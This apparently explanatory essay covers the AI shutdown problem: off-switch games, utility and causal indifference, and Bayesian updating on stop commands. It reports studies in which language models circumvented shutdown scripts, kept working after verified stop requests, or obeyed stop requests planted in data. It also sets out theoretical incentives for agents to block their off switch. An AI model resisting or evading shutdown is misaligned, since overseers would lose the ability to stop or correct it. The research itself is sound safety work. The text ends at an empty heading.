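# Stopping an AI system without teaching it: what is lost when a shutdown command carries no evidence about human intent

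## The difference between stopping a system and correcting it

People need a way to halt an AI system that acts on its own, whether a physical switch, a typed instruction or a signal from another program. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to build a system that accepts a shutdown command, and the proposals differ in how the command affects the system afterwards. Some make the system treat the command as information about what people want from it, while others make it halt without learning anything, so that it later carries on exactly as before.

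*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that illustrates the difference. The robot can stay indoors and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so its designers score a carried box at 1 and a round of sorting at 0.6. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. If somebody then switches it back on, what, if anything, should it do differently?

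There are at least four things it might do:

- Nothing new. It goes out again at the next chance, rain or no rain.
- It stays in when it rains and goes out when it is dry.
- It stays in always. A trip that pays 1 in dry weather and 0 in rain averages 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so a robot that simply counts its rewards drifts indoors.
- It keeps going out, and finds a way to keep people from reaching the switch.

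Nobody would want either of the last two, and Orseau and Armstrong aim to rule them out. Choosing between the first two is harder because it depends on whether the designers got the scoring right. Orseau and Armstrong assume they did, in which case the robot has nothing to learn from the operator running into the rain and should go back to work. But if the designers forgot that water ruins the motors, the operator's reaction may be the only evidence of the danger that the robot ever gets.

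### The basic terms

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that takes it from its current state to an action. A reward is a number that scores what has just happened, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent improves its policy through trial and error so as to collect more reward in total. Murphy's textbook-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), writes the quantity to maximise as

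V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

the expected sum of rewards R over the states s and actions a that follow from a starting state s₀ under a given policy.

Decision theorists describe the same idea in more general terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a utility function as assigning real numbers to consequences, with higher numbers for better ones. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Picking the policy with the highest expected total reward is one instance of maximising expected utility, so the two vocabularies are interchangeable for most purposes here.

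The overseer is whoever has the right to stop or correct the agent. A stop is any command or signal that halts the agent, temporarily or permanently. An interruption is a stop that changes what the agent does now but not its later aims or preferences. A correction changes the agent's later behaviour by changing its objective, its beliefs about that objective, or its learned policy.

Whether pressing the stop button only interrupts a robot or also corrects it depends on the robot and on what people do during the pause. A robot with a fixed program resumes the same program when the power returns, so the press is only an interruption. The press also corrects the reward-counting robot, though nobody meant it to, because the lost rewards push its learned policy towards sorting. A robot that keeps a running estimate of what the operator wants may revise that estimate after the press, which is also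 a correction and perhaps a welcome one. An engineer may also use the pause to rewrite the reward function, in which case the rewriting corrects the robot and the stop only provides time to do it.

Some of the literature uses these words more loosely. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Their requirements group together attempts to "alter or turn off the system", and they describe shutdown as "a brute form of correction". In the stricter terms above, shutdown alone may correct nothing, because it ends the behaviour but can leave the faulty aim in place when the system is turned back on.

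Legal rules mostly concern stopping a system. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". That wording does not specify what the system should do differently after a restart. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding stopping requirements. None of the forty fully specifies when operation may resume.

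### When a stop counts as evidence

An agent can learn about human wishes from a stop only if P(stop | wishes), the probability its own model assigns to a stop given what people want, differs between possible wishes.

Suppose the warehouse robot entertains two hypotheses: the operator minds its working in the rain, or she does not. It begins with a 20% probability that she minds. Its model also holds that an operator who minds would stop it on 90% of rainy outings, while one who does not mind would still stop it on 10% of them, for other reasons. After one stop in the rain, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she minds as

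(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

One press raised the robot's estimate from 20% to 69%. If lightning cuts the power instead, the estimate stays at 20%. Lightning is equally likely to strike whatever the operator wants, so its probability, say one in a thousand, appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. The physical effect on the robot may be the same in both cases.

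The contrast with lightning comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which studies a robot that must decide whether to leave its own off switch working. The paper also points out that the robot's model may treat the person as an ordinary part of the environment, pressing the switch at random with some fixed probability. The robot then learns no more from her press than from a lightning strike, even if she has excellent reasons for pressing, because what it can learn depends on its model of her. Similarly, an operator who halts the robot every day at noon to eat lunch does so deliberately, but a robot that knows the schedule learns nothing about its work from the press.

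A stop that fails this test can still be evidence of something else, such as a fact about the system's surroundings. The robot that drifts indoors has learned that trips outside often earn no reward, but it has formed no view of what the operator wants. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of AI agents at work and logged what seven language models did next. One request told the agent that it had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text to process) and should terminate immediately. The model Kimi K3 took this as news about a deadline and replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

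The test also explains why it matters who sent the command. If a stranger can plant a convincing stop request in a file, then such requests turn up even when the operator is happy for work to go on, and P(stop | wishes) differs less between the possibilities. Biyani and colleagues gave the models a tool for checking a request's signature, and compared the results with runs that had no such tool. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the share of responses that failed to comply was higher without it:

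| Model | With signature check | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |

DeepSeek showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, and the two sets of runs differed in other ways, including that the runs without the tool tried fewer points in each session, so this evidence is only suggestive. Doubt about the sender probably explains part of the result. But trusting every message is also risky. When the experimenters hid a stop request in data that the agent read during its task, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 requests and Fable 5 obeyed one.

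### Why stopping needs designing at all

Most machines, such as toasters, cannot plan to avoid being switched off. An agent that chooses actions for their expected results and can foresee being stopped may try to prevent it, because a stopped agent cannot finish its task. As Stuart Russell put it, in a line that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent with beliefs b that compares Q\*(b, OFF), the most reward it can expect if it switches off now, with Q\*(b, not OFF), the most it can expect if it carries on. Switching off yields zero reward from then on, so the optimal policy is to carry on whenever Q\*(b, not OFF) is above zero.

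Suppose the warehouse robot would earn an expected 40 more points today if nobody pressed the button, and there is a 10% chance that somebody presses it before the robot earns any of them. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected gain is 0.9 × 40 = 36 points. If it blocks the button, its expected gain is 40 points minus any points lost by blocking. A robot that maximises expected points will therefore block the button if doing so loses it fewer than 4 points.

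Soares and colleagues conclude that for almost any utility function, an agent has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can score higher by continuing. This incentive doesn't depend on a fear of death or a built-in drive to survive. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, notes that if shutdown means a return of zero, the agent gains by either preventing shutdown or causing it, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. For example, an agent facing a long run of penalties would gain by pressing its own shutdown button.

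*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way an agent could fail to shut down, even when shutdown is its assigned goal. Steps towards shutdown are useful to this agent, but if training leaves it confusing them with the goal itself, it may stay on indefinitely so that it can keep collecting reward for approaching the switch.

How far this applies to real systems is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that survival may help an agent achieve one goal without helping it achieve its goals overall, particularly if they include respecting human preferences. He also argues that a request to shut down is a credible signal that continuing could end badly, so an agent that takes the signal seriously may prefer to stop. The objection seems right for agents that care about what people want and have a model in which people's requests pass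 the likelihood test. A robot that maximises a count of boxes meets neither condition unless somebody builds it to. The argument for resistance is best read as describing what a plain maximiser does by default, which leaves open how many real systems resemble one.

The experimental results are similarly mixed. Thorstad reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models, partway through a set of maths problems, learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. With an explicit instruction to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been confusion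 about which instruction took priority.

Biyani and colleagues tested newer models and found much lower rates of noncompliance when the signature check was available. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Of the failures in the developer sessions, 60.8% came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, and in about a quarter the model said that the task took priority. That explanation may not be the real cause. Still, an agent that verifies a command to stop and keeps working because the task is unfinished is behaving as the argument predicts.

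### Three families of design

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, sort the proposed remedies into three families, which they name indifference, ignorance and uncertainty.

- Indifference: designers adjust the agent's reward or utility function so that it gains nothing and loses nothing by a stop.
- Ignorance: the agent plans as if the stop were certain never to happen, and so has no reason to prepare for it.
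- Uncertainty: the agent is unsure what it ought to be aiming at, and reads a person's decision to shut it down as evidence that being off is better than staying on.

Everitt and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong that indifference and ignorance are equivalent in a certain sense. Orseau and Armstrong's solution to the warehouse problem, a robot that learns to act as though it will never be interrupted again, combines elements of both. More importantly, neither approach requires the agent to consider why someone pressed the button. In the purest versions, the press doesn't change the agent's beliefs about what humans want. Only the uncertainty approaches depend on the press passing the likelihood test.

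A robot that takes no lesson from the button will not learn to shun the yard, and it will not learn to guard the switch. Against that stand three possible losses:

- It may repeat the error. If going out in the rain was a mistake, the robot makes the same mistake on the next wet day, and somebody has to be there to stop it again.
- It may miss what its overseer could have taught it. Leading the robot to a covered route shows it a better way to do the job, and a design that screens out human intervention may screen out that lesson along with the stop.
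- It does not find out why it was stopped. The cause might have been the rain, the box it was carrying, a person standing in its path or the end of a shift, and each of these would call for a different change.

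## How a shutdown command becomes evidence about what people want

The uncertainty approach starts from the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a human and a robot both want the best outcome for the human. She knows how much she would like a given action, but the robot has only probabilities for this, because she cannot write down her preferences completely enough to program them in. Dylan Hadfield-Menell calls such set-ups assistance games, and in an interview with Filan (2021) he described them as a way to think about AI without assuming an obvious and measurable goal.

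### The robot's options and the human's reply

Suppose the warehouse robot comes across a stack of old crates and considers crushing them. Write U for what this would be worth to the operator. U is positive if she would be glad to see the crates gone and negative if she was saving them. The robot moves first, and it has three options:

- Crush the crates at once. This bypasses the operator, whether by disabling the off switch or in some other way, and the result is worth U.
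- Announce the plan and wait. The operator can press the switch, which is worth 0, or let the robot go ahead, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | Operator says stop | Operator says go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Crush at once | U | U |
| Ask and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In the model, the robot decides whether the operator can use the switch. When Filan questioned this, Hadfield-Menell answered that the purpose was to measure a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the model needs an option with no oversight. A real machine would have that option if it were capable enough to keep people away from the button.

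Let π(U) be the probability that the operator lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U to her. The robot's incentive to defer is then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

The first part is the expected value of asking, and the second is the expected value of the better of the robot's two options without asking. If Δ is above zero, the robot leaves the switch alone because doing so best serves its objective.

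A rational operator lets the robot go ahead when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. By Theorem 1 of the paper, Δ is never negative with such an operator, and it is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero.

### An example in numbers

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the operator has no use for the crates and a 0.3 probability that she is saving them. Crushing them is worth +10 in the first case and −20 in the second.

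- Crushing at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

So Δ is 7 − 1 = 6, which is the expected loss that the operator's veto prevents (0.3 × 20). If the robot's best guess had been to switch off, asking would instead have let it collect an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 = 7. In general, Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. Neither can be negative, which is enough to prove Theorem 1.

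The press also changes what the robot believes. A rational operator always stops it if she is saving the crates and never stops it if she isn't, so after a stop the probability that crushing them is bad becomes

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0) = 1.

It was 0.3 before. If she says nothing and lets the robot carry on, it falls to 0.

The argument holds even for a robot that is nearly sure of itself, though its incentive to ask shrinks. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example, adapted from Stuart Russell, in which an assistant named Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, while asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90% sure she wants the room, and asking is still better, but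 only by 40.5 to 40.

### Why asking a rational person cannot hurt

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts, Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left another in an unpublished note. In symbols,

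Σ P(e) × max EU(action | e) ≥ max EU(action),

where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe, e, and EU is expected utility. The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best action in light of what turned up. The right side is the value of choosing now. Looking first can't do worse on average, because the agent is still free to take the action it would have taken anyway. It does better whenever some possible observation would change the choice.

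The theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Getting the evidence must also leave the agent's options and utilities unchanged. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds other conditions, including that the agent's choice must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about.

Neth points out that deferring is also slightly different from learning. A robot that only learns the operator's answer can still choose what to do afterwards, whereas a robot that defers has to follow her answer. If the operator is rational, this difference has no effect, because she makes the choice the robot would make if it knew what she knows. The robot in the crate example therefore gets 7 either way.

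### Replacing the operator with a random cut-out

Now take the operator away and wire the switch to a faulty cut-out that trips 30% of the time, whatever the crates are worth. The robot halts exactly as often as it did before. But the cut-out is as likely to save worthless crates as valuable ones, so leaving the switch connected is worth only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The robot does better to disconnect it and crush the crates, which is worth 1. If the cut-out does trip, the probability that crushing is bad becomes

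(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.3,

which is what it was already.

| | Rational operator | Random cut-out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a stop | 30% | 30% |
| Value of crushing at once | 1 | 1 |
| Value of deferring | 7 | 0.7 |
| Incentive to defer, Δ | +6 | −0.3 |
| Belief that crushing is bad, before a stop | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The same belief after a stop | 1 | 0.3 |

This example adds payoffs to the lightning comparison from the previous section. The robot loses as much working time to the operator as to the cut-out, but it has an incentive to keep her switch because she is more likely to press it when the action is bad.

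The cut-out also shows why Neth's distinction matters. If the robot could watch the cut-out and then choose its own action, it would neither gain nor lose anything by watching, which is consistent with Good's theorem. If it gives the cut-out control, it loses 0.3. The value of information therefore explains why a robot should want to hear from people, but the case for letting them decide also requires that their decisions be good enough.

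### People who sometimes get it wrong

Real operators make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human, who lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

β measures how error-prone she is. When β is close to 0, she is rational, and as β grows without limit, her answer approaches a coin toss. In between, she errs mostly when little is at stake.

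Here is what different values of β do to the crate example:

| β | Stops robot if crates are worthless | Stops robot if she is saving them | Value of deferring | Belief that crushing is bad, after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | 0% | 100% | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 12% | 98% | 6.06 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 38% | 73% | 2.74 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 48% | 55% | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

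As β rises, deferring becomes less valuable and a press from the operator becomes weaker evidence. Crushing at once is worth 1, so the robot stops deferring when β reaches about 95. By then, a press gives it almost no evidence about what the operator wants.

Theorem 2 gives a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override).

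An override here means that the operator goes against what the robot would have done on its own. The second term is the value that would be lost if her overrides came at random. The first term is the value her judgement adds. π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely she is to allow an action as it becomes more valuable to her. The formula multiplies the average slope by the robot's variance because a discerning operator helps a robot more when the robot knows less.

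The crates have only two possible values, so the normal distribution doesn't fit them, but Δ can still be split into the same two terms. For a normal belief, the first term equals the covariance between π(U) and U, and for any other belief the covariance can replace it. With the rational operator, the covariance is 6.3 and random overrides would lose 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, so Δ = 6. With the cut-out, the covariance is zero and the loss is the same, so Δ = −0.3.

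If the average slope is zero or negative, the robot won't defer, however uncertain it is. The slope can also be small for a sensible operator who almost always gives the same answer, because the robot could have predicted that answer without asking.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and allow any belief and any pattern of human error. Their method makes it easy to see how much error a robot would put up with. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability ε in either case, deferring in the crate example is worth

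7 × (1 − ε) − 6 × ε = 7 − 13ε,

which beats acting at once as long as ε is below 6/13, or about 46%. That is a lot of error. The tolerance depends heavily on the robot's starting belief, though. A robot that was 99% sure the crates were worthless would stop deferring to an operator who erred more than about 2% of the time.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that Wängberg and colleagues unrealistically model a mistaken human as trying to minimise her own utility, and that their robot never really learns what she prefers. They recast the problem as a signalling game, in which an informed player sends messages to an uninformed one. The human's messages are her preferences between possible actions, and the robot learns her utilities from them. The main results still hold. The robot always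 stays under the supervision of a rational human, but if her reasoning is limited, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making the robot as uncertain as possible. They simulated a robot that receives a noisy observation of the human's preference, and varied how uncertain the robot remained after seeing it. More uncertainty always strengthened the incentive to wait, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. When it was more uncertain than that, it failed to act on things it had good reason to believe. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, so keeping a more complex system willing to wait probably means losing more value.

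### Agents that learn nothing from the switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that an agent will probably have an incentive either to preserve itself or to switch itself off if it does not treat being switched off as evidence that its estimate of utility is wrong.

When the cut-out stops the robot at random, waiting for a possible stop is worth some fraction of E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and zero. If E[U] is positive, the robot prefers to disable the switch and act. If E[U] is negative, it prefers to turn itself off. If the probability that the operator is saving the crates were 0.4 instead of 0.3, crushing them would be worth 6 − 8 = −2, and a robot wired to the cut-out would shut down immediately. With a rational operator, waiting would be worth 6. The robot is indifferent only in special cases, such as when E[U] is exactly zero.

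Making the robot uncertain also doesn't help if it can't reduce that uncertainty. A robot that gives the crates a 70:30 chance and can learn nothing more behaves exactly like one that is certain crushing them is worth +1. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said his model differs from that of Soares and colleagues on this point. He said their agent cannot get more information about its utility, and under that assumption the only way they found to make it accept oversight was a form of indifference.

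The claim applies to agents whose utilities nobody has adjusted. Designers of indifferent agents know about the two opposite incentives and set the payoffs to cancel them out. The crate example suggests that this takes deliberate engineering, but it doesn't show that the engineering can't succeed.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, takes another route to a similar division between two things an agent might learn from an override. The override could be evidence about the goal itself, or it could correct an error in how the agent is pursuing a goal it already has right. An agent that expects neither has a reason to weaken people's power to override it, other things being equal. An agent that is uncertain of its objective has the opposite incentive. The second kind of lesson matters because even a robot that knew the operator's preferences perfectly might have misread the label on a crate.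 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, where they note that a robot with the right utility function may still lack some fact that the human has, and so do something she knows to be disastrous.

### A game with only one round

The off-switch game ends as soon as the operator replies. The robot's belief that crushing is bad jumps from 0.3 to 1, but the robot has no decisions left to make. The gain of 6 comes entirely from the crates surviving, so wiping the robot's memory a second after the press would not change any payoff in the example. Theorem 1 requires the robot to expect, before it asks, that the operator's stops will be aimed at bad actions, but it does not require the robot to remember the stop afterwards.

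What a robot learns from a shutdown command is useful only if it has later decisions to make, such as what to do with a second stack of crates. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a version with many rounds. In each round, the human orders the robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot chooses whether to comply. The value of each action depends on ten features, which in a real task might include speed or safety, and only the human knows how much weight each feature deserves. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and uses them to evaluate a new set of actions each round. In simulations, it achieved more value than a robot that always obeyed, and its advantage grew as the orders accumulated. The result shows that a robot can use what it learns in one round in later rounds, but it doesn't show how much a stop alone would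 teach, because an order that picks one action out of ten carries more information than a bare stop.

More rounds also reduce the robot's uncertainty, and with it the robot's reason to defer. Filan asked what happens when the robot has learned everything it can from human behaviour, since it then seems to be back in the position of the agent that Soares and colleagues considered. Hadfield-Menell replied that people's preferences may drift, so there may always be something new to learn. He added that if the robot had set up its inference correctly and truly resolved its uncertainty, it wouldn't need an off switch. This second reply is reassuring only if somebody can tell a robot that has resolved its uncertainty from one that wrongly thinks it has.

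The game also assumes that the operator's reply is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. Another simplification is that the operator knows exactly what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the guarantee of deference can fail once each side has information that the other lacks.

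### Preferences before and after a request

Before hearing from the operator, the robot in the off-switch game decides whether to leave the switch working. Thorstad asks what an agent should do once it has been asked to shut down.

Thorstad's target is a set of theorems in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), which suggest that agents meeting some fairly mild conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of their shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. In Thorstad's account, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. If it prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the outcome it expects with one, it will choose to make a press less likely.

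Thorstad replies that the theorem describes what the agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. He compares this with walking his dog, who picks up something foul and drops it when told to. The dog would generally rather eat it, but once told to drop it, he would rather do that. Likewise, an agent might prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop once asked.

One reason its preference might change is Thorstad's point that a request is a credible warning, which should raise the agent's estimate of the risk of disaster. He gives no figures, but a small calculation shows how the argument works. Say finishing a task is worth +10, with a one in a thousand chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Continuing has an expected value of 9.99 − 1 = 8.99. Now suppose people would ask the agent to stop 90% of the time if a disaster were coming, and 5% of the time if not. After a request, the probability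 of disaster is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018.

That is still less than 2%, but the expected value of continuing has fallen to about −7.9, so the agent does better to stop. It also has a reason to avoid preventing people from asking it to stop, because its expected value at the outset is about 9.4 if they can ask and it complies, instead of 8.99.

This is the same mechanism as in the off-switch game, which Thorstad cites as one source of the idea. But here the agent has to update its beliefs, because the request doesn't physically halt it. If its beliefs didn't change, it would still value continuing at 8.99 after being asked to stop.

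The result depends a good deal on the 5%. People shut systems down for maintenance, to save money and at the end of a shift. If they asked for a shutdown in half the cases where nothing was wrong, the probability of disaster after a request would be about 0.2%, and continuing would still be worth about 8.2. An agent that accurately estimated how often people make routine requests could therefore treat a bare "please stop" as weak evidence and carry on. Thorstad partly anticipates this by suggesting that people could also express how strong their concerns are, which would make serious warnings easier to tell from routine requests.

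His second argument doesn't depend on any change in the estimated risk. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences may prefer a course of events in which someone asks it to stop and it stops. That conflicts with one of Thornley's conditions, under which the agent is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what follows.

A defender of the theorems could answer that future agents may be badly confused about human preferences, or may not care about them, however emphatically people state them. Thorstad accepts that this would block his argument but says that somebody has to argue for it. Thornley does argue that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad thinks this falls well short of showing that an agent would be so unconcerned that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The disagreement is then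 about what kind of agents training produces, and neither the theorems nor the dog example can settle that.

The Google DeepMind experiments described earlier provide only indirect evidence here. The models' resistance also disappeared when the researchers told them they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. That fits the idea that what people say along with a command affects whether a model obeys it. But the explanation contained no warning of disaster, so the result is better evidence for explaining requests clearly than for the kind of updating Thorstad has in mind.

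Benavoli and colleagues also make the preference for shutdown depend on the request, but they write this dependence into the utility function. The robot takes the human to prefer shutting down if she says "shut down" and staying on if she says "don't shut down". They note that this simple rule is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. A robot that has the rule can tell from the command what it should do now, without having to conclude anything about the crates.

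## How indifference and interruptibility designs keep the command from teaching anything

An indifferent agent also has a rule about the button written into its utility function. The hard part is setting the payoffs so that the agent has no preference about whether anybody presses it. Soares and colleagues study this in a three-step model. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether somebody has pressed its shutdown button, and then takes a second action a₂. Its programmers supply two utility functions, U_N, which describes its normal job, and U_S, which rewards it for shutting down.

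Simply switching from U_N to U_S when somebody presses the button leaves the agent with the incentives described earlier, to prevent a press or to cause one, depending on which function gives it the higher expected payoff. An agent that wants a press but can't reach the button might do harm so that people press it. The programmers could pick a payoff for shutdown that balances the two functions at the start, but it would soon be out of date. An agent that won the lottery, for example, would suddenly have much more to lose by stopping.

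### Compensating the agent for a stop

The remedy, which Soares and colleagues adapt from Stuart Armstrong, is to work out the balance separately for each action the agent might take:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does.

Here o is what the agent observes, and the compensating term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

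The first part adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

Suppose the warehouse robot expects to score 40 points on a normal day and 1 point for a safe shutdown. If it spends time blocking the button, it loses 2 points but reduces the chance that someone presses it from 10% to 1%.

| | Leave the button alone | Block it |
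|---|---|---|
| Chance of a press | 10% | 1% |
| Utility if nobody presses | 40 | 38 |
| Utility of shutting down | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility without compensation | 36.1 | 37.63 |
| Compensation f(a₁) | 39 | 37 |
| Expected utility with compensation | 40 | 38 |

Compensation stops the robot from blocking the button, and the chance of a press no longer affects the totals. Soares and colleagues prove in general (Theorem 5) that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it believed that nobody was going to press the button. It won't give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely.

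After a press, the agent has already taken its first action, so f(a₁) is a constant. Adding a constant to every option's score doesn't change which option is best, so the agent picks the second action that scores highest on U_S alone.

A stop therefore cannot teach the agent anything about its job. The agent plans as if no stop will come, and once one does, U_N no longer influences what it does. While somebody carries it in from the rain, the robot might correctly conclude that its designers forgot about water in the motors, which is a fault in U_N. But the robot is now maximising U_S, which only concerns shutting down, and the conclusion does not change U_N, because U_N is a fixed function and not an estimate that evidence could revise. The model ends with the second action, but if somebody restarted the robot with the same two functions, it would go back to the same job with the same fault.

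### The coin and the mechanical arm

The formula for the compensated agent averages U_N over the cases in which nobody presses the button. This causes trouble if the agent can influence when the button is pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility rises to 10 and it builds the arm.

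The arm has no effect on the coin, but the agent treats the absence of a press as good news about the coin and so arranges for the button not to be pressed. Arbital's article *Utility indifference* describes the same fault in a variant where the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%. Such an agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then behave as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

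An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever its luck is bad, so that people press the button for it. In this design, then, the agent treats a press as evidence about coins and lottery tickets, but never about what its overseers want.

An agent that plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button also has no reason to prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey a shutdown command would take some extra effort, which slightly lowers U_N. Leaving the feature out would be terrible according to U_S, but the compensation rises to cover that loss, so the agent leaves it out no matter how small the saving or how great the danger.

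### Separating the press from its causes

Soares and colleagues suggested that a different kind of reasoning about the button might stop the agent from managing the news in this way. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a repair called causal indifference, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(no stop)] + E[R_S | do(stop)],

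where R_N and R_S are the normal and shutdown utilities again. The notation do(stop) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that something outside the model sets the button to "pressed", regardless of what would normally have caused a press. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand tells you nothing about the weather.

With the button held at "not pressed", the coin still lands heads half the time, whether or not the agent builds the arm. Both options are worth 5, so the agent gains nothing from the arm, and any downside to building it is a reason not to. This also helps with the machinery problem, because the second half of the sum covers a world where a stop command has arrived, so the agent has to count the harm done by machines that won't halt. If the penalty for that harm is large enough, the agent writes the extra code.

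In the crate example from the previous section, a press from a rational operator raised the probability the robot gave to crushing the crates being bad. It went from 0.3 to 1. Under do(stop), it stays at 0.3, because a press imposed from outside has no connection with her wishes. Causal indifference removes the link between the press and its causes. This stops the robot from drawing a false conclusion about the coin, but it also stops the robot from learning that crushing the crates is bad, because the operator's wishes are one of those causes.

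*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gets a similar result with stand-in events. The agent's reward depends on two events it can't influence, one that it can't distinguish from a button press and one that it can't distinguish from the absence of a press. The first could be a rare electrical fault in the button's wiring. A press affects the agent's reward only when the fault caused it, so the agent responds to every press as if it were the fault. The formal definition requires each event to be statistically independent of the reward that goes with it, which means the event can't be evidence about that reward. The agent therefore treats its overseer's command like the lightning strike in the first section.

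Carey and Everitt point out that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed. Their proof that such an agent can be safely instructed has to assume that indifference leaves the overseer vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. Arbital also warns that an agent that ignores the real correlations between the button and everything else may assign a very low probability to the world it is actually in.

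### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

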